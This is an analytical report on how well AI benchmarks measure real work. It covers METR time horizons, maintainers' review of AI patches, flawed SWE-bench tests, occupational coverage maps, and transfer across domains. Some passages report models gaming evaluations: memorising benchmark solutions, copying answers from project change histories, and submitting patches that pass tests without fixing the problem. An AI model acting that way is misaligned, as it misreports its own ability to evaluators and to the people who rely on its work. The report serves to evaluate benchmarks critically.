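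The 5- to 18-fold gap between maintainers' and contractors' times comes from the four tasks for which METR has both. o1's average score on these tasks was 0.43. The same formula gives an average success rate of 80% based on maintainers' times and 33% based on contractors'. Treating partial credit as a success rate is crude, but the result is consistent with METR's conclusion that contractors' times are the better guide.

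Four tasks are too few to generalize from, and results varied widely even between tasks of similar length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five attempts at a task that took a contractor 69 minutes, but scored zero in all 11 attempts at Issue 11. All three models date from 2024, when the best horizons were under an hour. Current models could probably add comments to ten files.

The contractors and the models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools or statistical methods that the code used. The models knew these, but seemed to have trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. The match between contractor times and AI success may therefore be partly a coincidence, and it could disappear as models improve at one of these skills faster than the other.

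*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have drawn a stronger conclusion from this experiment. Most software development is high-context, so a study of when AI will automate programming jobs should compare AI with people who know the code. METR instead chose tasks that need little context, which makes the comparison fairer but the tasks less like the job. Kwa and colleagues partly address this by arguing that new employees also arrive without context and begin to be productive after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might acquire context in the same way. METR's suite can't test this possibility because its longest task takes 30 hours.

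An agent also has to meet a higher standard to save time for high-context workers. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to assess each attempt. If they could do a job themselves in five minutes, an agent would have to succeed 70% of the time just to make up for the time spent reviewing. Easy jobs were quicker to assess than average, so the real threshold is somewhat lower. On a long job, even a low success rate can be worthwhile. One of the six tasks took a maintainer nearly four hours, so a few successes in a hundred attempts might have made up for the time spent checking, but the models scored zero every time.

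The price of a job doesn't depend on which people researchers time, but it didn't correlate with o1's success on SWE-Lancer. *OpenAI's Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025)* describes jobs that range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. The benchmark grades its engineering tasks with tests of the whole program, which experienced engineers verified three times. Price may not have correlated with success because the benchmark's makers had to decide what counted as a correct result before they could write the tests. If part of the original price paid for working that out with the client, the most expensive jobs may have become easier when they were turned into benchmark tasks.

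### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In August 2025, METR tested whether code that passes automatic tests is ready to use. It had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. The agent couldn't see the tests they had written for their own solutions, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

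The 38% is close to what METR would expect from a model with a one-hour horizon. This does not fit well with the experiment on METR's own code, because the 1.3-hour figure comes from maintainers' times, and newcomers would presumably have needed longer. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval is ±19 points. The grading also differed, with tests deciding success here and maintainers judging the results on METR's own issues.

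Only four of the 15 submissions passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three broke formatting or typing rules. One did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four ready to merge, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the issues. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that the agent had done a useful part of the work for someone who could spot what was missing. For all 15 submissions, the average repair time was 42 minutes.

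METR's reviewers had not worked on the two projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, which have unusually high standards. In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the reviewers were four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a change that a programmer submits for review.) They reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, and did not tell them which patches were by AI.

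The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that their decisions depend a good deal on taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

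The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. A third group worked but had long-winded code or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many issues went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

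METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The ratio is so large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. At a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers success by about 15 percentage points near the middle of the curve, so a 35-point drop equals more than two doublings, or about a factor of five. The exact horizons are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond most of the data.

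The agents in this study got one attempt and no feedback. The human patches had an advantage because most developers revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. An agent told that it had ignored a naming convention could probably fix the problem, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The study is therefore better evidence of how far a company can trust unreviewed code than of what the models could achieve with a reviewer's help. METR thinks the gap may partly explain why AI slowed experienced developers in its early-2025 trial.

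There is little evidence that the gap is growing. The models' scores with the maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, but this result depends heavily on which models and projects are counted. The difference falls to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when only models that led the field at release are included, and it reverses for scikit-learn alone. As with the messiness factors, the evidence that models succeed less often is much stronger than the evidence that they improve more slowly.

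### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can also make models look worse than they are. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

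The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests fail any solution that lacks a function called get_annotation, although that name doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.

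The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. Claude Fable 5 reportedly scored 95.0%, which leaves 25 problems unsolved. If the audit is right, the model must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements or memorized them.

OpenAI found direct signs that models remembered some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the version of the Django framework that introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions word for word. A single percentage doesn't show how much overly strict tests lower a model's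 score or how much memorised solutions raise it.

Estimates of the number of flawed problems differ. In one review, Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems were flawed, though *Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR showed its maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that reject working code, because a maintainer may reject working code that is badly written. The samples also differed, since METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check, while OpenAI deliberately picked the problems that its model found hard.

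OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement because models seemed to have memorised less of it, but soon withdrew this advice as well. *OpenAI's Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, but a separate audit of the whole set also found many faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports that audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the same class names as the original solution. Other flaws favoured the models. According to *The Decoder's OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes.

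Better tests would solve only part of the problem. A program can check whether code does what the issue asks, but METR's maintainers also rejected working code because it would be hard to read or maintain. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks and trained human graders, as in GDPval, and acknowledges that this takes far more resources than running a test program.

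## Which occupations and skills the benchmarks cover

Even a perfectly graded coding benchmark tests only programming. Finding out how much other paid work benchmarks include requires comparing their tasks with the duties of real jobs. O*NET makes this possible because it breaks each occupation into short task descriptions. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify the contents of 43 agent benchmarks, which have 72,342 tasks in total.

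### From a benchmark item to an occupation

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 each benchmark item's instruction, such as "build a music recommendation system", along with two lists of human work, and asked it for every entry that applied. The first list sorts work by domain. It starts with O*NET's 23 job families, such as legal occupations, and divides them into occupations and their tasks. It includes physical work, but 743 of the occupations and 5,806 of the tasks involve a computer. The second list sorts work by skill, meaning here an activity that recurs in many jobs. It has four broad categories, such as interacting with others, which are divided into 41 activities, such as getting information.

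The music system clearly involves the skill "working with computers", but its domain is less obvious. The system could belong to media because of its content, or to computer and mathematical work because somebody has to program it. Both answers are defensible because the instruction doesn't specify who wants the system or how to build it. Items can also have several labels, and 77% fall into more than one domain.

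Many benchmarks contain hundreds of nearly identical tasks, so Wang and colleagues labelled only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They drew items from each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost nothing to that benchmark's coverage. People then checked the labels on 90 sampled items and agreed with about 90% of them, though an appendix describes the check as covering 20 items from each benchmark, with similar results. The checkers were judging labels the model had already proposed, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently. An error rate of around one in ten could not produce the dominance of programming that the study found, but it could badly distort the counts for the smallest categories.

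### Where the items cluster

The items are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. The share may be lower, since *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, counts 5.2 million employees in the field, which would be between 3% and 4% of US jobs. Office and administrative support employs 18.2 million people, but benchmarks have only 3,186 items for it, compared with 8,622 for computing. These item counts come from the summary and don't fully match the paper's.

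The benchmarks include few tasks from management, architecture and engineering, or legal work, and the main reason can't be that AI agents work on computers while these jobs are physical. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each O*NET task as digital or physical. By these labels, management is 88% digital, but it gets only 1.4% of the benchmark items. Architecture and engineering is 71% digital and gets 0.7%, and legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%.

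Two skills, getting information and working with computers, account for most of the benchmark items. Wang and colleagues estimate each skill's share of employment by weighting the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's rating of the skill's importance there. Getting information has a share of 3.1% and working with computers 2.4%. The average across all 41 skills is 2.4%, so both are at least as important as the average skill. They dominate the benchmarks partly because almost anything an agent does on a computer counts as working with computers. The near absence of interaction with other people is more revealing, because most jobs require it. For example, The Decoder points out that benchmarks barely cover communicating with supervisors.

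SWE-bench, a set of faults in open-source Python projects, covers 3 of the 23 job families (13.0%) and 7 of the 41 skills (17.1%). GDPval covers 11 job families (47.8%) and 24 skills (58.5%), and no other benchmark in the study exceeds it on either count. GDPval reaches this coverage with the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, while SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. Adding more Python faults to SWE-bench would hardly change its coverage.

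*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does well on this measure partly because OpenAI used O*NET to design it. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital, which gave 44 occupations. The experts who wrote the tasks also matched each one to O*NET so that the tasks would be spread across each occupation's duties. The benchmark therefore covers many occupations, but with only five published tasks for each.

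### A stricter count

Mercor, a company that supplies AI labs with expert labour and evaluation data, published a similar map, *A benchmark map of the US economy*, in October 2026. Mercor used a language model to match the prompts of 29 benchmarks to O*NET tasks, following the method of Wang and colleagues. It counted a task as covered only if at least five prompts matched it. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%, and only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task.

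| | Wang and colleagues | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 43, saturated or not | 29, none of them saturated |
| Unit of the main figures | Job families and skills | Tasks and occupations |
| Needed for coverage | One item | Five prompts for the same task |
| Result | 57% of job families, 85% of skills | 4.9% of tasks, 23% of occupations |

The counting rules explain most of the difference. If the only legal items in any benchmark were four exercises in drafting wills, Wang and colleagues would count the whole legal family as covered, while Mercor would count no legal task as covered.

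In Mercor's map, 16 of 22 job families (73%) have at least one covered occupation, compared with 57% for Wang and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the choice of benchmarks. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family so that software and research would not dominate, and it included its own APEX benchmarks, which test legal work among other things. It counts five of seven legal occupations as covered. Wang and colleagues found that legal work makes up only 0.3% of items, but that is still nearly 60 items, so the two findings are compatible.

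Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. That figure is probably too high, because any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is, as Mercor acknowledges. Leaving out saturated benchmarks has the same effect for tasks that models already do well. The figure also relies on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result, since someone might pay its experts to help build benchmarks that fill the gaps. Outsiders can't fully check the map because it includes APEX prompts that Mercor keeps private.

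The map does show that, among tasks AI is likely to affect, those in occupations with a larger total wage bill are somewhat more likely to have benchmark prompts. Mercor's list covers lawyers' tasks heavily but barely covers those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI.

### Why coding tasks dominate

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience". Coding tasks can be easier to grade, for example. SWE-bench grades code automatically by running tests. For GDPval, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade every result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each took more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

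Coding tasks are also easier to collect. Open-source projects publish their bug reports, the code before and after each fix, and their tests. An accountant's equivalent records are usually confidential. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, which excludes a large part of office work.

AI judges make grading much cheaper, but people still have to help prepare the criteria. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 130 tasks from 35 occupations, reports that grading a full run costs about $2 with a cheap judge. Before that, annotators had to help write and review an average of 36 pass-or-fail criteria per task. A cheap judge can also pass work that people would reject, as happened on the Remote Labor Index.

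Easy grading matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and every attempt needs a grade. A test program can grade as many attempts as a company's computing budget allows, but one expert would need about 15 years to grade 10,000 attempts the way OpenAI graded GDPval. AI companies can therefore train models most easily on the kinds of task that are easiest to put in a benchmark.

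This makes the sample biased as well as narrow. If models are best at work that a program can grade, and benchmarks consist mainly of such work, then a typical benchmark score will overstate what models can do in the rest of the economy. The size of the error depends on how much training on some tasks improves performance on others. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether the gains extend to tasks that are harder to check. It has seen models improve at puzzles from an undisclosed game that the models' developers are unlikely to have used in training, so the gains do extend to some untrained tasks.

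The bias would matter less for forecasts if models improved equally fast on both kinds of work. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues that models do worse on the messier tasks found outside benchmarks, but that this "messiness tax" may only shorten the tasks they can handle by a constant factor, without slowing the trend. This is plausible and fits METR's comparison of tidier and messier software tasks, but nobody can confirm it for occupations that have hardly any benchmarks.

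### What low coverage implies

*AI Agents for Human Work*, the project website of Wang and colleagues, warns that progress on skewed benchmarks may not bring broad productivity gains. That may be true, but low coverage alone is weak evidence for it. If no benchmark includes a court clerk's tasks, we don't know whether a model would do them well. A clerk would learn more about that by trying the model on some old files than by looking at the coverage figures.

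The warning is more convincing as a claim about incentives, because benchmarks give developers a target and fields without them may get less attention. However, AI companies also train and test their models on material they don't publish. Mercor says it connects experts in hundreds of fields with AI labs, so the labs are evidently paying for expertise well outside programming. Both maps also leave out older benchmarks that score answers to single questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many seemingly neglected fields have plenty of these.

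The number of benchmarks in a field is also a poor guide to how well models do in it. Wang and colleagues examined records of agents' attempts and found that agents could handle more complex tasks on their own in design than in most other fields, while their success in software engineering fell sharply as tasks became more complex. On JobBench, the best system scored 39.2% on computer and mathematical tasks and 47.8% on office and administrative tasks. These scores give reason to doubt that models are always worst where benchmarks are scarcest, though they don't prove that the system is better at office work, because the tasks in the two groups may not be equally difficult.

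### Should benchmarks resemble the economy?

One defence of the emphasis on software is that people in every field use it. An agent may find duplicate payments in a company's accounts by writing a short program. O*NET would classify that task as accounting, but a coding benchmark would have tested some of the skill it requires. Wang and colleagues accept that coding ability could speed up work in other domains, and object only that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to those domains. In the accounting example, the agent also has to know whether two identical payments are a mistake or two instalments of the same bill. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* offers a different defence, that software engineering is an "incubator" in which developers learn to build agents for other work. Both are reasons to study coding closely, but neither shows that coding scores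 measure accounting ability.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that benchmarks shouldn't try to represent the economy, and call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from O*NET's list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models quickly pay for themselves. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 domains, including chip design, quantitative trading, law and software engineering, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

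This is a sensible way to choose tasks for someone who wants to know where AI companies will earn money first. It does not show how much existing work AI can do, and it makes the benchmark depend on a forecast of which customers will be profitable. If insurers turned out to be among the most profitable, GDPx would have no tasks that could show it.

Measured by pay, computer and mathematical work in the US is worth about $564 billion a year and management about $1,326 billion, according to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*. A benchmark that allocated items in proportion to pay would have more than twice as many management items as computing items. The current emphasis on coding is easier to justify by expected AI revenue, or by programming's role in AI research, than by the value of the work people do today.

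Li and colleagues chose JobBench's tasks using a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like AI to take them over. The researchers kept occupations with an average above 3 and ranked them by total wages. For reporters, the duty with the strongest demand was checking facts against source material, so in one JobBench task the agent must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance. A coverage map would also count GDPval's task for reporters as journalism, but that task is to edit a story from a packet of sources that someone has already assembled.

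GDPval and JobBench use different criteria to decide which work matters, but both then exclude much of the same work. JobBench includes only duties that an agent can do digitally and that its researchers could evaluate, and GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people. Both would exclude a reporter's interview with a reluctant source, however valuable it was and however much the reporter wanted help with it.

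## Does coding skill predict performance in other domains?

The gaps in benchmark coverage would matter less if coding scores predicted performance in other domains. Coding scores could do this in two ways. Models that can complete two-hour coding tasks might also complete two-hour accounting tasks, in which case their level of ability would transfer. Or they might complete only two-minute accounting tasks but improve at them as fast as they improve at coding. Only the growth rate would then transfer, but a forecaster could still estimate when models would be able to complete two-hour accounting tasks.

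### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared nine benchmarks and added data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR worked mainly from published scores, but many leaderboards give only one overall percentage per model. That isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope β of the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its own results. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

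Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and a model completes 25% of them. With an assumed slope of 0.6, the model's horizon is about 34 seconds, but if the true slope were 0.3, it would be about 10 seconds. When METR used an assumed slope on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons, but the assumed slope came from that suite. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope, the same assumption made progress look faster than it was.

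Some of the human times are also rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 contest mathematics problems and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, he used the times similar problems had taken him when practising for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. METR therefore treats each benchmark's result as noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates programs and websites much as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or around two minutes. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. One reason for the gap was inaccurate mouse clicks, which the OSWorld paper, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, found in more than 75% of a sample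 of failures. METR doubts that this fully explains the gap, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure.

For driving, METR counted an hour on the road without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task. By this measure, the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. This is weak evidence about self-driving in general, because the data come from Tesla owners, who may turn the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. Tesla's software is also separate from the language models in the other comparisons, so we can't infer from its slow progress whether a language model's gains in coding carry over to other domains.

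### When length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. When the slope of this relationship is 0.6, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, compared with less than 1.3 when the slope is 0.25. METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if more than half of the models on it had slopes below 0.25.

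Success on video questions depended only weakly on the length of the video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope of the success curve is only about 0.14. Extending such a curve far beyond the data gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean the model could do 17 hours of human work. A person can skip through a long video to find the relevant scene, so the length of the video isn't the time the question takes. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs in order to answer, and even that length had little or no relationship with success, probably because questions about long videos need no more steps of reasoning than questions about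 short ones.

The slope can also be misleadingly steep. LiveCodeBench would have the same slope as METR's suite only if its hard problems took 40 times as long as its easy ones, which METR considers unlikely. The hard problems are probably harder for reasons other than length. On a set of difficult science questions, the slope flattened as models approached the top of the scale, because the best models did nearly as well on slow questions as on quick ones.

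METR found that time horizons were growing exponentially or faster in every domain it examined, but this finding applies only to domains where a time horizon makes sense. For the others, METR recommends reporting the plain percentage score.

### Computer use since 2025

The two-minute horizon is now out of date. It came from the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on a verified version of that benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, introduced a successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled user a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the agent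 is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another AI model.

Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI reports the full-completion rate, which is the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes per task. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a full-completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, so it passed an average of about 43% of the checkpoints on the tasks it didn't finish.

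Companies often publish only the higher of the two figures. The later results below come from OpenAI, from Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, and from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners.

| Model | Source of the figures | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
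| Claude Opus 5, two entries | Snorkel AI | 31.4% and 44.3% | 68.3% and 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, via Steel.dev | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, via Steel.dev | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% |

These figures aren't comparable enough to rank the agents. Steel.dev warns that an August release of the benchmark changed some tasks and their grading, that OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline, and that Anthropic altered tasks and grading for its run. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with full-completion rates 13 points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. Still, every later full-completion rate in the table is well above 20.6%, so agents have very probably improved.

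METR's shortcut allows a rough comparison with software. If every task took 1.6 hours and the slope were 0.6, Opus 4.8 would have a horizon of about 20 minutes and Opus 5 one of 40 to 75 minutes. On its own suite, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for the older Opus 4.6, more than thirty times the estimate for Opus 4.8. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, because an agent that misses one of 27 checkpoints fails the task, but strict grading alone can't explain a gap that large.

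Length does affect success on the new benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes. But short tasks were often hard too. Judging by the average partial score of five models, only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. One requires closing a pop-up that moves around the screen, and the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks where its last screenshot showed it. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends in software horizons transfer "only partially" to computer use. However, the benchmark's makers selected tasks for their complexity, so simple short tasks were unlikely to be included, and the real relationship between length and difficulty may be stronger.

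The agents' main weakness has also changed since METR's study. It was poor clicking, but agents now fail because they forget a constraint, miss a message that arrives mid-task, guess when they should ask, or don't check the result. Less than 7% of their activity is recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Several of these faults resemble the ones that make messy software tasks difficult, so reducing one set may help reduce the other.

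### Workers grade AI answers

Mathematics and computer use make up a small part of paid work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech covered far more of it in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) by asking experienced workers to grade AI answers to 6,648 tasks from O*NET. They used GPT-4 to select tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, then used GPT-5 to turn each task into realistic examples of about 150 words that contained all the information needed.

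The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and were limited to 700 words. Each worker had at least six months of experience in the occupation and graded five answers to the same example, without being told that they came from AI. A score of 7 out of 9 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits. Of more than 60,000 grades, 60% were 7 or higher. About 50% indicated work that matched an average worker's, and 27% indicated better work.

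Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues applied their own analysis to METR's software data, the drop was 1.08. A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 53% of ten-hour tasks at the first slope and 34% at the second. METR's average slope is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase. METR fits a separate curve to each model. A single curve for weak and strong models together would be flatter, which may explain why Mertens and colleagues got a smaller number from the same data.

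The slope determines how workers would experience automation, and the paper's title refers to the two possibilities. If the curve is steep, a model's success on tasks of a given length can quickly go from rare to almost certain, like a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, success rises gradually on short and long tasks alike, like a rising tide.

In the survey, computer and mathematical tasks had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase, close to the average for all occupations, though the slopes for legal work and several other job families were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The survey therefore doesn't show a steep slope for coding and flat slopes for other work in general, so the difference from METR's result must come largely from the kind of test. METR's agents have to produce something that works, often through a long chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result.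 The survey's models wrote a short answer, and a worker judged whether it looked good enough.

A complete prompt may also remove much of what makes a long job hard. Workers estimated that the average computer and mathematical example would take a person about 20 hours, yet a model could answer it in 700 words. If people normally spend much of that time collecting information, the prompt makes the job easier without changing its estimated length. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their examples exclude work with files, software or repeated conversations. They also point out that the word limit should have hurt longer tasks most, which would make the slope steeper, and 84% of answers stayed under 600 words.

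Inaccurate time estimates would also flatten the slope. The workers estimated how long each example would take, usually after seeing the AI's answers. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, and they consider an error that large implausible. Smaller errors could still explain part of it. Excluding METR's shortest tasks from the comparison barely changed the result.

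Converted to METR's units, the survey's slope is about 0.08 per doubling, far below the 0.25 at which METR considers a horizon meaningless. Mertens and colleagues report a horizon that doubled every 2.7 months, but the curve is so flat that a gain of two percentage points in the success rate doubles the horizon. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models went from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. That is fast, but far slower than a doubling time of 2.7 months suggests.

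### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores are correlated even across different fields, and Epoch's Capabilities Index relies on this correlation. In statistical terms, one underlying factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. Epoch AI also reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon was highly correlated with the index until METR's suite became too easy, so coding results were a good indicator of how models ranked in general.

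A high correlation between coding scores and scores in another domain doesn't show that models perform equally well in both. If every model's score in law were exactly half its score in coding, the two would be perfectly correlated, but a model that completed 80% of the coding tasks would complete only 40% of the legal ones.

The correlation may not reflect a shared ability either. Newer models have generally used more computing power and are better at nearly everything. Any two skills that improve over the same years will be correlated, just as height and vocabulary are in growing children. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models with similar release dates and computing power, and see whether the better coders were also better at law.

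Some comparisons suggest that the models have different strengths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score on OSWorld 2.0, but GPT-5.5 was better at visual precision and Opus 4.7 at tasks that require knowing when to ask the user. On the leaderboards that Snorkel AI published in November, Gemini 4 Argon led in legal work, Muse Wonder in manufacturing decisions and Grok 4.7 in insurance underwriting, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 shared first place on a coding benchmark. However, these models are all near the top of the field, and correlations look weaker within such a narrow group, so coding skill could still predict performance in other domains across a wider range of models.

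The survey of workers is weak evidence that model size isn't the only factor. Larger models did better mainly on short tasks, whereas newer models improved about equally on tasks of all lengths, even after Mertens and colleagues controlled for size. But newer models may have had more computing power for a given size, so computing power could still be the common cause.

Alternatively, developers may buy training data for every field that benchmarks cover and improve each one separately. Scores would then rise together without any skill carrying over, and fields for which nobody bought data would lag. The best test is a task that developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models have improved at one such task, Epoch's puzzles from an undisclosed game. Another is MirrorCode, in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch. Models do nearly as well on it in programming languages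 with little available training data as in common ones. Both results suggest some general ability, but Epoch is less sure about tasks whose results are harder to check, including much of office work. A developer could learn more by giving one copy of a model extra training in coding alone, then comparing it with an unmodified copy on law or accounting.

The common factor could also partly be skill at a particular kind of test, since most of the benchmarks give complete instructions and require an answer that can be checked. If so, the index should predict much less about tasks with a different structure. Epoch has one such task, a long board game that models play repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. They play fairly well at first but have shown little or no improvement with practice, which employers take for granted in people. Epoch also suggests that gains in the index may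 come largely from models reasoning coherently about more material at once. That would be a general ability, useful for long documents in any profession but not necessarily for dealing with a moving pop-up.

### Levels and growth rates

The evidence is fairly clear that a model's level of performance in coding doesn't carry over to other domains, so a 12-hour horizon on coding tasks doesn't imply a 12-hour horizon in another line of work. How the work has to be done seems to matter more than which occupation it belongs to. In the survey, where every task came as a self-contained text, success rates ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, and computing was below average at 56%. When an agent has to work through a screen, horizons are tens of times shorter than in software. For the physical task of making coffee, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon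 at about two minutes.

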